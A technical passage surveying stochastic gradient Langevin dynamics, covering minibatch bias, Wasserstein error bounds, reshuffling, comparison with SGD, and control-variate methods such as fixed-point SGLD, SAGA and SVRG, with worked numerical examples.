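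The same experiment tested the Stein discrepancy, which can detect the bias. Like the consistency proof, it uses the fact that the posterior average of Ag is zero for every suitable test function g, where A is the generator of the diffusion. The discrepancy is the furthest that the sample average of Ag gets from zero over a chosen class of functions. Choosing the step size by this discrepancy gave an intermediate value, whose sample looked most like the true posterior. In its standard form, the calculation needs the exact gradient at every sampled point, which means a full pass over the data each time. *The Polynomial Stein Discrepancy for Assessing Moment Convergence* (2024) reduces the rest of the computation by using polynomial test functions, and its version ran about 70 times faster than a widely used kernel version.

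In their review *Stochastic gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo*, Nemeth and Fearnhead (2019) also warn that standard diagnostics are unsuitable for these samplers. They note that on difficult problems, people have usually judged SGLD by its predictions on held-out data, not by how closely its samples match the posterior. A sampler can predict well without having the right variance, so those results provide little evidence about the accuracy of posterior averages.

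Repeating the run with half the step size is a check that takes less computation. If the first-order expansion is accurate, the bias will halve. In the quadratic example, x = 0.01 gives 1.090 times the correct variance and x = 0.005 gives 1.045. Twice the second figure minus the first is 1.000, so combining the two runs in this way also removes most of the bias. At x = 0.1 the same calculation gives 0.976, because second-order terms are no longer negligible. The correction doubles the Monte Carlo error of the second run, which also needs twice as many steps to cover the same simulated time.

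### Sharper bounds on the whole distribution

The expansion applies to one smooth function at a time. To bound the error of the entire stationary distribution, theorists often use the Wasserstein distance of order two, W₂, which is the smallest root-mean-square distance between paired draws from two distributions, over all ways of pairing them. Until recently, the most general W₂ bounds limited the error from minibatching only to order √ε, although the bias in the Gaussian example is of order ε. Shaw and Whalley called the question of whether the bound was loose or the Gaussian was a special case a well-known open problem.

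Li and Wang (2022), in *A sharp uniform-in-time error estimate for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, obtained order ε, but their assumptions include bounded gradient errors. Paulin and Whalley (2026), in *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, removed that restriction. They assume that the curvature of U lies everywhere between two positive constants m and M, and that the gradient error does not change too quickly with w. For small enough steps, their bound in the present convention is

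√m W₂ ≤ 6εM√d + min(εσ₄²/4, √ε σ₂).

Here σ₂² and σ₄⁴ are the posterior averages of the second and fourth powers of the norm of the error in ∇U. The first term accounts for discretisation and the second for minibatch noise. The second term is of order ε if the fourth moment is finite.

The improvement comes from a better comparison of the noise in a single step. Earlier proofs used the same injected noise for SGLD and the full-gradient chain, so each step separated the two chains by the full minibatch error, of order ε. But the injected noise is much larger, of order √ε, and adding a small mean-zero perturbation to a wide Gaussian hardly changes its shape. An inequality from Paulin and Whalley's *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient sampling methods via Gaussian convolution inequalities* (2026) puts the distance between the two noise distributions at order ε^(3/2). Errors from about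 the last 1/ε steps still affect the chain, and their squares add up. Squared errors of order ε³ therefore give a total distance of order ε, whereas the squared errors of order ε² in earlier proofs gave √ε.

The fourth moment matters because the blurring may not smooth out rare, very large errors. Paulin and Whalley consider a standard Gaussian target and a gradient error that equals ±σ/√p with small probability p and is otherwise zero. The error has variance σ² for every p, so the variance of the stationary distribution doesn't depend on p either, and it agrees with the quadratic formula above. But as p goes to zero, the W₂ distance from the full-gradient chain's stationary distribution approaches a value of order √ε. So no bound of order ε that depends on the noise only through its variance can hold for every noise distribution.

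The new bound's constants are loose. In the quadratic example at x = 0.01, the true W₂ distance is 4.4% of the posterior standard deviation, while the bound gives 27% if the batch noise is roughly Gaussian and would give 70% with only the √ε term. The bound also requires the target to have a single peak with positive curvature everywhere, and it weakens as the target gets flatter in some direction (smaller m).

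### Random reshuffling

All these formulas assume that each step draws a fresh batch. Under random reshuffling, the minibatch errors at a given w sum to exactly zero over an epoch, so if early batches push w too far in one direction, later ones tend to push it back.

An epoch has n/b steps, and the effect of each step on the chain fades after about 1/x steps, so the correction from reshuffling helps most when nx/b is well below 1. Shaw and Whalley derived the exact variance under reshuffling for a Gaussian model. The table applies their formula to the running example, with 195 batches per epoch. Each entry is the percentage by which a source of error inflates the variance. The last column is averaged over the epoch.

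| x | Discretisation | Minibatch noise, fresh batches | Minibatch noise, reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.05% | 0.8% | 0.05% |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 8.5% | 3.6% |
| 0.1 | 5.3% | 89% | 81% |

At x = 0.001 the chain's memory lasts about five epochs, and reshuffling removes nearly all the minibatch bias. Reshuffling makes little difference at x = 0.1, where the memory lasts only a small fraction of an epoch. For small x, the minibatch part of the bias is proportional to x with fresh batches but to x² under reshuffling, so discretisation becomes the main source of error as x shrinks.

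A reshuffled chain has no single stationary distribution, since its distribution depends on the position within the epoch. At x = 0.01, the minibatch part of the excess variance is 2.0% at the start of an epoch, rises to 4.8% about 56 steps in, and then falls back. Averaging over whole epochs smooths out this variation, but samples taken only at the ends of epochs would show a smaller bias than the chain's average.

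Shaw and Whalley proved a W₂ bound for reshuffling beyond the Gaussian model, assuming that the loss on every possible batch is strongly convex. The minibatch term in their bound is of order ε, while the best comparable bound for fresh batches at the time was of order √ε. They concluded that the number of steps needed to reach a W₂ error of τ is proportional to 1/τ for reshuffling and 1/τ² for fresh batches. Paulin and Whalley later proved the 1/τ rate for fresh batches too when the fourth moment is finite, so the difference between the rates was partly due to the older proof. The evidence in favor of reshuffling now comes mainly from the Gaussian calculation and experiments.

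Shaw and Whalley ran logistic regression on two real datasets, with 4,435 and 2,126 examples, and a simulated one with 1,024. They computed the correct posterior mean from a million Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples and averaged the SGLD results over 10,000 repetitions. As the step size shrank, the error in the mean fell faster under reshuffling than with fresh batches, and it oscillated within each epoch as the theory predicts. All three problems are convex and have at most about a hundred parameters.

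For neural networks, the evidence in these sources comes from optimisation. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) compares sets of stochastic-gradient-descent runs from the same starting point, using a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. With the same batch size, learning rate and number of steps, runs that sampled without replacement within each epoch spread out much less than runs with independent batches. The updates in the runs without replacement were also correlated in time, which formulas for independent noise leave out.

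Changing the order of the batches can reduce the bias further. Shaw and Whalley (2025), in *Randomised Splitting Methods and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, introduce symmetric minibatching, which lowers the minibatch bias of optimisers with momentum from second to fourth order in the step size. They explain that this improvement depends on momentum, which SGLD lacks. Lau and colleagues use a different scheme in their learning-coefficient runs, shuffling once and then repeating the same order. Shaw and Whalley say that their proof extends to this scheme, but with a worse dependence on the number of batches per epoch.

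## When does the sampler behave like plain stochastic gradient descent?

SGLD behaves like stochastic gradient descent (SGD) when its step size is large compared with b/n², where b is the batch size and n is the number of data points. Minibatch noise then outweighs the injected noise, so removing the injected noise, which turns SGLD into SGD, hardly changes where the chain goes. With a million data points and batches of 100, b/n² is 10⁻¹⁰, so even a tiny step can be large in this sense.

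In a direction where the single-example gradients have variance s, the minibatch noise and the injected noise are equally strong at ε = 4b/((nβ)²s). People usually make ε proportional to 1/n, so at β = 1 the ratio of minibatch noise variance to injected noise variance grows in proportion to n. SGLD moves w by εnβ/2 times the gradient of the mean loss, so εnβ/2 corresponds to SGD's learning rate. Making ε proportional to 1/n keeps that rate constant as the dataset grows, which is natural for anyone used to optimisation.

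### Two chains on the same minibatches

Brosse, Moulines and Durmus (2018), in *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, worked out how this choice affects the stationary distribution. They take β = 1 and draw fresh batches with replacement. They assume that each example's loss is convex, with bounded second, third and fourth derivatives. They also assume that the curvature of U, the negative log posterior, is at least m everywhere, with m proportional to n, so the posterior has a single peak with a width of order n^(−1/2). They measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance W₂, as in the bounds above.

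If ε = c/n for a small enough constant c, the stationary distributions of SGLD and SGD are within a distance of order n^(−1/2) of each other. Full-gradient Langevin sampling comes within the same order of the posterior, but SGLD does not approach it. In Bayesian linear regression with one parameter, the distance between SGLD's stationary distribution and the posterior stays above a positive constant as n grows.

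To compare SGLD with SGD, the proof runs both chains on the same sequence of minibatches. Let Δ be the gap between their parameters. Because every loss is convex and the batches are shared, each gradient step pulls the chains together and multiplies the expected squared gap by at most 1 − εm/2. SGLD's injected noise then adds εd, where d is the number of parameters. In the long run the gain can at most balance the loss:

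(εm/2) E‖Δ‖² ≤ εd, so E‖Δ‖² ≤ 2d/m.

W₂ uses the best possible pairing and this is one possible pairing, so W₂ is at most √(2d/m), which is of order n^(−1/2).

The step size cancels in this argument, so the bound also covers steps small enough for SGLD to sample the posterior accurately. At such steps, SGD stays close to the minimum, and the two distributions are close only because the posterior is narrow. For the bound to be evidence that SGLD resembles SGD, both distributions must be much wider than n^(−1/2), which is why the linear-regression result is needed.

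In full-gradient sampling with ε = c/n, the gradient removes the same fraction of the distance to the minimum at each step whatever the dataset size n, so the sampled variance stays too large by the same percentage. The W₂ distance between the sampler's distribution and the posterior still falls as n grows, because both shrink to a point.

### The two contributions to the variance

Brosse and colleagues also derive the stationary covariance. For one parameter, let a be the average second derivative of the single-example losses at the minimum, v the variance of those second derivatives across examples, and s the variance of the gradients there. With a flat prior, their formula becomes

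V ≈ [1 + εn²s/(4b)] / [na − (εn²/4)(a² + v/b)].

When v = 0, this is the quadratic formula derived earlier for fixed step sizes. The 1 in the numerator comes from the injected noise, and deleting it gives the variance of SGD. The new term v/b accounts for gradient noise that grows as the chain moves away from the minimum, because the gradients of examples with different curvatures differ more there.

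The formula is exact for linear regression. For other models, it has an error of order (εn)^(3/2). When ε = c/n, this error does not shrink as n grows, but the contribution from the injected noise shrinks like 1/n, so the error can exceed it for a large dataset. The contribution from minibatch noise is of order εn and remains the leading term when c is small.

The table applies the formula to estimating a Gaussian mean with a = s = 1 and v = 0. The batch size is 100 and the step size is ε = 0.2/n, so each gradient step removes a tenth of the distance to the minimum.

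| n | Step size ε | Posterior variance | Injected contribution | Minibatch contribution | Total ÷ posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2×10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 1.05×10⁻³ | 5.3×10⁻⁴ | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 2×10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.05×10⁻⁴ | 5.3×10⁻⁴ | 6.3 |
| 100,000 | 2×10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 1.05×10⁻⁵ | 5.3×10⁻⁴ | 54 |
| 1,000,000 | 2×10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.05×10⁻⁶ | 5.3×10⁻⁴ | 530 |

Minibatch noise contributes the same variance in every row, and this is all of SGD's variance. Adding data narrows the posterior but not the sampler's distribution. At n = 100,000, the injected noise supplies only 2% of the sampler's variance. If the minibatch noise is Gaussian, the W₂ distance between SGLD and SGD at this n is about 0.0002, far below the general bound of 0.0045.

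Tempering delays the changeover. With β = 1/log n and the same fraction removed per step, the noise ratio at n = 100,000 falls from about 50 to about 4. Lau and colleagues used smaller steps in their learning-coefficient runs. With the prefactors calculated earlier, 0.019 and 0.052, the changeover occurs at gradient variances of about 53 and 19. The injected noise still dominates in directions with smaller variance.

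The constant distance from the posterior also requires the gradients to differ between examples at the minimum. If the model fits every example exactly, as in the deep linear networks of Lau and colleagues, minibatch noise adds nothing to the numerator. Real regression data contain noise, so s is normally positive.

### Experiments on logistic regression

Brosse and colleagues tested the predictions on simulated logistic regression with two parameters and n observations, where n ranged from 100 to 100,000. They set ε/2 to the reciprocal of an upper bound on the curvature of U, which is a large step even for full-gradient sampling. They ran each chain for about n/4 steps and averaged over 100 runs. With full gradients, the distance between the average of the samples and the posterior mode fell as 1/n. With SGLD and SGD, it levelled off at around 0.2, and the variance of the samples also levelled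 off.

Minibatch noise does not bias the mean in the quadratic model, so the error in the mean comes from the logistic loss, which rises more steeply on one side of its minimum than on the other. Because of this asymmetry, the larger the variance V, the further the mean is from the mode. To leading order the shift is −U‴V/(2U″), where the primes denote derivatives at the minimum. The ratio U‴/U″ does not grow or shrink with n, so the shift falls as 1/n if V does and stays constant if V does.

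The 1/n slope for full-gradient sampling may reflect Monte Carlo error as well as bias, since Monte Carlo error also falls as 1/n in this design as the posterior narrows and the runs get longer. Longer runs would reduce Monte Carlo error, so it can't explain the plateau for SGLD.

The second test was a logistic regression on subsets of Covertype, a dataset for predicting forest cover, with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 training examples. With ε = 2/n, the variance of the minibatch gradients grew as n² for both SGLD and SGD, as expected from the theory. At large n, the two methods had nearly indistinguishable test losses. Fixed-point SGLD, a correction analysed in the same paper, did better, but the plotted range of test losses at n = 100,000 was only 0.5022 to 0.5036. Brosse and colleagues left full-gradient sampling out of this test because of its computational demands.

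### Smaller steps or larger batches

The remedy is to shrink the step size faster than 1/n, increase the batch size with the dataset, or both. If the step size ε is proportional to n^(−r) and the batch size b to n^q, then εn²/b is proportional to n^(2−r−q). Brosse and colleagues recommend r + q = 2. The step size must then be proportional to 1/n² if the batch size is fixed, and the batch must be a fixed fraction of the data if the step size is proportional to 1/n.

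This rule keeps the noise ratio from growing but does not send it to zero. The sampled variance remains too large by a constant percentage, as it does for full-gradient sampling at ε = c/n. That percentage goes to zero only if r + q exceeds 2.

The total computation is of order n however the change is divided between step size and batch size. The chain needs about 1/(εn) steps to decorrelate, which is of order n^(r−1), and each step uses n^q examples. The total is therefore of order n^(r+q−1), which is n when r + q = 2.

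In the Gaussian-mean model the constants match as well. If the sampled variance may exceed the posterior variance by a small fraction δ, full-gradient sampling and small-batch SGLD each need about 1/(2δ) passes through the data to decorrelate from their starting positions, or 10 passes at a tolerance of 5%. SGLD takes more steps but reads less data at each. So once the step is small enough for plain SGLD to sample this posterior accurately, minibatches no longer save computation.

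### What does SGD sample near a minimum?

SGD with a fixed learning rate does not settle at a point, so it has a stationary distribution of its own. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, calculated it near a minimum. They assume that the loss is quadratic there, with a positive definite Hessian A, that the minibatch noise is Gaussian with a constant covariance, and that the learning rate κ is small enough for a continuous-time process to replace the discrete steps. The stationary distribution is then a Gaussian centred on the minimum, and its covariance C solves

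CA + AC = (κ/b)Σ.

In one dimension this gives a variance of κs/(2ab), so doubling the learning rate or halving the batch size doubles the variance. The formula does not include the number of data points. Mandt and colleagues ran a linear regression on a wine-quality dataset and measured a covariance that closely matched the prediction.

This Gaussian generally differs in shape from the posterior, whose covariance is A⁻¹/n. If the model is well specified, Σ approximately equals A near the true parameters and the solution is C = (κ/(2b))I. The SGD iterates then spread equally in every direction, whereas the posterior is narrower in directions where the loss curves more sharply. SGD would have the posterior's shape only if the minibatch noise were equally strong in every direction.

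Mandt and colleagues also find the learning rate that brings SGD closest to the posterior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

κ* = 2bd/(n tr Σ).

The learning rate κ* = 2bd/(n tr Σ) corresponds, through κ = εn/2, to an SGLD step size of ε = 4bd/(n² tr Σ). At this step size, minibatch noise and injected noise have the same total variance, so minibatch noise makes up in total for the injected noise that SGD lacks. If the learning rate κ is held fixed, it exceeds κ* by a factor proportional to n/b, so SGD's stationary distribution becomes too wide compared with the posterior as the dataset grows.

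Even with the best learning rate, SGD's variance can be far from the posterior's. In a well-specified model with two parameters and curvatures of 1 and 0.001, the posterior variances are 1/n and 1,000/n, but SGD at κ* has a variance of about 2/n in both directions. This is about twice the posterior variance in the steep direction and about 1/500 of it in the flat one.

SGLD always keeps its injected noise, so it does not have this problem in flat directions. Its noise ratio is also lower there, because s equals the curvature in a well-specified model. The same chain can therefore behave like SGD along steep directions and like a posterior sampler along flat ones.

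Mandt and colleagues recognise that constant-step SGLD overestimates the posterior covariance, but they get the size of the correction wrong. They print the minibatch term as εn/(2b) times the noise covariance, whereas their own update rule gives εn²/(4b). The printed term would put the changeover to SGD-like behaviour at a step size of order b/n instead of b/n², and at n = 100,000 it would underestimate the noise ratio by a factor of 50,000.

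### Broken detailed balance and circulating currents

*Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles* (Chaudhari and Soatto, 2017) drops the assumption that the loss is quadratic. It gives the stationary density of SGD as proportional to exp(−Φ(w)/T), with temperature T = κ/(2b). Here Φ takes the place of the loss, but equals it only if the noise has the same strength in every direction and at every w. Otherwise, SGD favours the minima of Φ, which may not be minima of the loss.

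The motion can also differ, even between processes with the same stationary density. A stationary process satisfies detailed balance if every move is as frequent as its reverse, so that a recording played backwards would look statistically the same. The Langevin diffusion satisfies detailed balance, but minibatch noise can break it. Probability then circulates steadily through the parameter space while the density at each point stays constant.

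Two dimensions are enough to see where the currents come from. Let the loss be quadratic with curvatures a₁ and a₂ along the axes, and let Σ₁₂ be the covariance between the two components of a single-example gradient. The strength of the circulation is proportional to

Σ₁₂(a₂ − a₁)/(a₁ + a₂).

Circulation requires unequal curvatures and noise that is correlated between the axes. The correlated noise pushes the chain out along a diagonal, and the drift brings it back faster along the steep axis than along the flat one, so the return path is curved. If Σ and A have the same eigenvectors, Σ₁₂ is zero and detailed balance holds, even if the noise is much stronger in one direction. Chaudhari and Soatto overstate the case when they treat any difference in noise strength between directions as a source of circulation. In a well-specified model, Σ is close to A near the minimum, so there should be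 little circulation there.

In SGLD, the injected noise has no preferred direction, so it adds nothing to Σ₁₂. The strength of the circulation relative to the injected noise is εn²/(4b) times the expression above, so it decreases with the step size, as do the other effects of minibatch noise.

Chaudhari and Soatto measured how uneven the noise is in neural networks. In small image classifiers, the rank of Σ was between 0.3% and 2% of the number of parameters, and its eigenvalues hardly changed between 20% of the way through training and the end. The evidence for circulation is weaker. They trained a small network on shrunken images of handwritten digits for 100,000 epochs and examined the frequencies in the movement of its weights. Slow oscillations stood out and the weights remained correlated over long periods, which they attribute to closed loops. But slow drift along flat directions would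 also produce long correlations. Their proof that the most likely paths are closed loops assumes that the circulating part of the drift has zero divergence, and in more than two dimensions such a flow need not form closed loops.

Zhu, Soh and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiable learning of dissipative dynamics*, measured irreversibility in SGLD. They fitted a stochastic differential equation to recorded chains, using neural networks for its unknown terms, and calculated the entropy production rate. This rate measures how easily one can tell the process from its time reversal, and it is zero exactly when detailed balance holds. In two small problems, least-squares regression and independent component analysis (which separates mixed signals), the rate fell as the batch size increased, then levelled off at the limit of numerical precision. The distance between the SGLD samples and those of a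 full-gradient chain followed the same trend.

Zhu and colleagues propose the entropy production rate as a diagnostic of sampling bias that does not require knowing the true posterior. A high rate is a useful warning, but a rate of zero does not rule out a large bias. A chain with a single parameter cannot circulate, so the Gaussian-mean sampler in the table satisfies detailed balance in the continuous-time limit even when its variance is 530 times too large. The comparison with full-gradient chains also does not reveal discretisation error, because those chains share it.

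## How much can control variates correct, and what does accuracy cost?

Smaller steps and larger batches both reduce the excess minibatch noise, but either way the sampler reads about as much data as full-gradient sampling. Control variates reduce the noise in the gradient itself. A control variate is a quantity with a known mean that the sampler subtracts from a noisy estimate to cancel part of its noise. For a minibatch gradient, a suitable choice is the gradient of the same examples at a fixed reference point. The correction removes almost all the minibatch noise if the posterior is concentrated around that point, but much less if the chain moves away from it.

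### Subtracting the noise at a reference point

Pick a point ŵ near the posterior mode and compute ∇U(ŵ) once from all the data. Fixed-point SGLD takes the usual SGLD step, but with the gradient estimate

ĝ(w) = ∇U(ŵ) + (nβ/b) Σ_{i∈B} [∇ℓ_i(w) − ∇ℓ_i(ŵ)] − ∇log p(w) + ∇log p(ŵ).

Averaged over all possible batches, the second term equals nβ[∇L_n(w) − ∇L_n(ŵ)]. The terms involving ŵ then cancel, leaving ∇U(w), so the estimate is unbiased for any ŵ. At w = ŵ, every difference in the sum is zero, so every batch gives the exact gradient.

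Away from ŵ, the noise depends on how much the single-example gradients change between the two points. Baker, Fearnhead and colleagues (2017), in *Control Variates for Stochastic Gradient MCMC*, bound it by assuming that each gradient changes by at most a constant L times the distance moved. With equal sampling probabilities,

E‖ĝ(w) − ∇U(w)‖² ≤ (nβL)² ‖w − ŵ‖²/b.

The bound grows with the squared distance from the reference point, so the correction can also increase the variance. Suppose that in some direction the single-example gradients have variance s at both the current point and the reference point, with correlation ρ between them. Their differences have variance 2(1 − ρ)s, so the correction helps only if ρ is above 1/2, and it doubles the variance if the gradients are uncorrelated. Nemeth and Fearnhead warn of this, and *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) plots an example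 in which the plain estimate's variance is roughly constant while the corrected estimate's variance rises with distance.

Each step now needs gradients at two points, so it takes 2b gradient evaluations instead of b. Brosse and colleagues leave out the first term of the estimate because they place the reference exactly at the mode, where ∇U is zero. If ŵ only approximates the mode, leaving the term out would centre the chain on ŵ in a quadratic model, so an error of one posterior standard deviation in ŵ would become an equal error in the estimated mean.

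### A regression with four data points

Brosse and colleagues use linear regression to separate two kinds of minibatch noise. In an example with four data points, the model is y = wx plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the loss is (y − wx)²/2. The loss is smallest at w = 1. With u = w − 1 as the distance from the minimum, the gradients are as follows.

| Data point (x, y) | Gradient at w | Gradient at the minimum | Difference |
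|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | u − 1 | −1 | u |
| (1, 0) | u + 1 | 1 | u |
| (2, 3) | 4u − 2 | −2 | 4u |
| (2, 1) | 4u + 2 | 2 | 4u |
| Variance | 2.5 + 2.25u² | 2.5 | 2.25u² |

The additive noise, with variance 2.5, comes from the residuals and is the same at every w. Subtracting the gradients at the minimum removes it. The multiplicative noise, with variance 2.25u², remains because the examples have different curvatures, and it is zero only at the minimum.

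With 25,000 copies of each point, n is 100,000 and the posterior variance at β = 1 is 4×10⁻⁶. The multiplicative noise has an average variance of 9×10⁻⁶, so the correction reduces the total noise variance by a factor of about 280,000. With batches of 100 and a step size at which each gradient step removes a tenth of the distance to the minimum, SGLD's variance is about 54 times the posterior variance. Fixed-point SGLD's variance is 5.28% too large, compared with 5.26% for full-gradient sampling.

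The Gaussian-mean model, a common test case in this literature, is even more favourable. All its examples have the same curvature, so it has no multiplicative noise, and fixed-point SGLD follows the same path as full-gradient sampling. Success on that model therefore can't be used to judge the noise that remains in other models.

### What the theory guarantees for concentrated posteriors

In a regular model, the typical squared distance between the chain and the mode is proportional to 1/n. The bound on the corrected noise contains n² times that squared distance, so it grows as n, while the variance of the plain estimate grows as n². In Brosse and colleagues' Covertype test, the gradient variance of fixed-point SGLD also grew in proportion to n. In their simulated logistic regression, the distance between the fixed-point average and the mode fell as 1/n, as it did with full gradients.

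Under the convexity assumptions that Brosse and colleagues used to compare SGLD with SGD, and a step size of c/n for a small constant c, the stationary distributions of fixed-point SGLD and full-gradient sampling are both within a W₂ distance of order √(cd/n) of the posterior. Full-gradient sampling needs a number of operations proportional to n to produce a sample with an error of order n^(−1/2), while the number for fixed-point SGLD does not grow with n.

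The posterior's width is of order n^(−1/2), so returning ŵ every time, without any sampling, would also achieve an error of that order. The factor √c makes the result useful, because a smaller c brings the sampler closer to the posterior relative to its width.

Baker and colleagues measure error relative to the posterior's width by bounding √m W₂, where m is the smallest curvature of U. They show that the computation needed to reach a fixed value of √m W₂ does not grow with n, provided that the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature stays bounded and that both the reference point ŵ and the starting point lie within a distance of order n^(−1/2) of the posterior mean. A more distant starting point adds only a logarithmic factor, but a more distant reference point has a much larger effect because the bound grows with the square of its distance from the posterior mean. Baker and colleagues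 describe this growth as linear in the text, but their formula contains the square.

The method also requires computation before sampling begins. Baker and colleagues show that, under the same convexity assumptions, stochastic gradient descent gets close enough to the mode in about one pass through the data. Computing ∇U(ŵ) takes a second pass.

The quadratic model used for the fixed-step bias shows how many gradient evaluations control variates can save. Suppose we allow the sampled variance to exceed the correct variance by a small fraction δ, the model is well specified, and curvature differs only modestly between examples. Full-gradient sampling then needs about n/(2δ) gradient evaluations to decorrelate from its current position, SGLD needs about (b + nβ)/(2δ), and fixed-point SGLD needs about b/δ. The table uses n = 100,000, b = 512 and δ = 0.05.

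| Method | Gradient evaluations, β = 1 | Gradient evaluations, β = 1/log n |
|---|---|---|
| Full-gradient sampling | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| SGLD | 1,005,000 | 92,000 |
| Fixed-point SGLD | 10,000 | 10,000 |

At β = 1, plain minibatching again doesn't reduce the work, but with tempering SGLD needs only about a tenth of the work to decorrelate. Fixed-point SGLD reduces the work by roughly another factor of nine, and after three decorrelated samples it has saved the 200,000 evaluations used to set it up.

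### Experiments outside the convex theory

Baker and colleagues compared SGLD, fixed-point SGLD and SAGA, a method with a moving reference point, on three problems of increasing difficulty. The first was logistic regression with batches of 500 on Covertype, a dataset of 581,012 observations. They varied the dataset's size from about 1% of the observations to all of them and included the search for ŵ in the running time. Fixed-point SGLD's advantage over SGLD grew with the size of the dataset, but SAGA did better than both.

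The second problem was to predict film ratings by matrix factorisation, using 100,000 ratings from almost 1,000 users and batches of 5,000. The third was a topic model of about 80,000 Wikipedia articles with batches of 50. Neither posterior satisfies the convexity assumptions. Fixed-point SGLD again improved relative to SGLD as the data grew, while SAGA was slow on both problems. In the topic model, all three methods were stuck for a while in what looked like a local mode. Fixed-point SGLD escaped first, then SGLD, and SAGA much later.

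These results show that the method can be useful outside the theory, but they are limited as evidence of sampling accuracy. The experiments measured prediction on held-out data, not the accuracy of the samples. Fixed-point SGLD also started near a mode that an optimiser had found, whereas the other two chains had to reach one on their own, so part of its advantage may come from the better starting point. Baker and colleagues suggest giving SAGA an optimised start.

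The same paper also uses control variates to reduce the random error of the final averages. At the end of a run, it adds a multiple of the recorded gradients to the quantity of interest and chooses the multiple that minimises the variance. The gradient has a posterior mean of zero, so this does not change the posterior average being estimated. This works poorly with plain SGLD gradients, since the guaranteed reduction in variance shrinks roughly as b/n. With fixed-point gradients, the guaranteed reduction does not shrink as n grows. But the adjustment can't remove the asymptotic bias. A chain in its stationary distribution has zero average movement, so its average gradient, and therefore the average adjustment, is zero even when that distribution is wrong.

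### SAGA and SVRG: reference points that move

Two other methods avoid the search for a mode by taking the reference from the chain's earlier states. Dubey and colleagues adapted both from optimisation to Langevin sampling in 2016. *On the Theory of Variance Reduction for Stochastic Gradient Monte Carlo* (Chatterji, Flammarion and colleagues, 2018) sets out the algorithms side by side.

SAGA keeps a separate reference gradient for each example:

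1. Before the first step, compute the gradient of every example at the starting point, and store all n gradients and their sum.
2. At each step, draw a batch and compute its gradients at the current w.
3. Estimate the full gradient as the stored sum plus n/b times the batch's total change, new gradients minus stored ones.
4. Take the Langevin step, replace the batch's stored gradients with the new ones and update the sum.

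Each step needs only b gradient evaluations, because the old gradients are already in memory. The problem is storing those n gradients of d numbers each. For a network with 100 million parameters and a million examples, that is 10¹⁴ numbers, or 400 terabytes in single precision. Linear and logistic regression require storing only one number per example, because each gradient is a multiple of that example's input.

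The stored gradients also go out of date, with an average age of about n/b steps. If the chain decorrelates much faster than that, the current position and the one at which SAGA stored the gradient are nearly independent draws from the posterior. Their expected squared distance is then twice the posterior variance, so SAGA has about twice the multiplicative noise of fixed-point SGLD. SAGA can also be very slow when it starts far from the mode. Baker and colleagues saw its gradient estimate hardly change while it was trapped, and this was worse for large n because the table takes longer to refresh.

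SVRG (stochastic variance reduced gradient) uses one reference point for all examples and replaces it every τ_r steps. At each refresh, it saves the current parameters as w̃ and computes the full gradient there. Until the next refresh, it uses the fixed-point estimate with w̃ in place of ŵ. It stores only w̃ and one full gradient, so the memory is of order d, but each refresh requires a pass through the data. With a refresh every n/b steps, it averages 3b gradient evaluations per step, 2b for the two batch gradients and b for the refresh. The refresh interval must also be tuned. *Langevin Monte Carlo* (2020) notes that SAGA has the advantage of needing a full gradient only at the start.

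*Improved Convergence Rate of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics with Variance Reduction* (2022) extends another optimisation method, SARAH, to sampling. SARAH computes each batch's gradients at the current and previous points and adds the difference to its previous estimate. The two points are always close together, but errors carry over from one estimate to the next until the next full pass.

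The early theory left it unclear whether moving references speed up sampling. Dubey and colleagues assumed that the gradient of the log posterior is bounded everywhere, which is false even for a Gaussian. *A Convergence Analysis for A Class of Practical Variance-Reduction Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2017) points out that Dubey and colleagues' error bounds for SVRG and SGLD are not directly comparable, so they do not show that SVRG is faster. It also criticizes the repeated full passes over the data.

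Chatterji and colleagues assume strong convexity and a limit on how fast the Hessian changes, instead of a bounded gradient. Ignoring logarithms and problem constants, variance-reduced methods need about n + √d/τ steps to reach a W₂ error of τ, and SGLD needs about d/τ². These counts are similar when τ is about √(d/n), roughly the width of the posterior. SGLD needs fewer steps when τ is larger than this, and more when it is smaller. This threshold is only a rough guide, because some of the omitted constants can grow with n. In their experiments, SVRG usually did worse than SAGA and the fixed-point methods.

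### What if there is no good reference point?

A single reference point cannot be close to every part of a posterior with several separated modes. When the chain moves to another mode, the gradients there may be nearly unrelated to those at ŵ, and the correction can add noise. A conference reviewer of the paper by Brosse and colleagues called control variates "unlikely to work beyond unimodal distributions" and rarely applicable in practice. Another reviewer welcomed the result as a justification for using fixed-point SGLD with a constant step size. The film-rating and topic-model results count against the stronger form of the first reviewer's criticism, although they do not show that the chains visited the different modes in the right proportions.

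Control-variate methods differ in how precisely the user must know the mode. Nagapetyan, Duncan and colleagues (2017), in *The True Cost of SGLD*, say that the method relies heavily on knowing the mode exactly, which is unrealistic. Their estimator omits ∇U(ŵ), so it is sensitive to errors in ŵ. Baker and colleagues keep that term, so their reference point only has to lie within about a posterior width of the mean.

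A sampler for the local learning coefficient can use the trained parameters w* as its reference point. The full pass that computes L_n(w*) can also compute ∇L_n(w*), so the setup adds little computation. The sampler should keep this gradient in the estimate, because training rarely stops exactly at a minimum of L_n. The gradient of the Gaussian factor around w* is known, so it adds no minibatch noise.

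The noise bound still depends on the squared distance from w*. In a direction with curvature a, the variance of the tempered local posterior is about 1/(nβa), which shrinks as the dataset grows. In an exactly flat direction, only the Gaussian factor confines the chain, so the variance is 1/γ for every n. The squared distance then stops shrinking, and at fixed β the bound grows as n², just like the variance of the plain estimate.

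This is only an upper bound, and the actual noise depends on how the gradients change along the flat directions. Suppose the regression above predicts w₁w₂x instead of wx, making it a two-layer linear network. The loss is then minimal along the whole curve w₁w₂ = 1. On this curve, the plain single-example gradients have total variance 2.5(w₁² + w₂²). With the reference at (1, 1), the corrected gradients have total variance 2.5[(w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)²].

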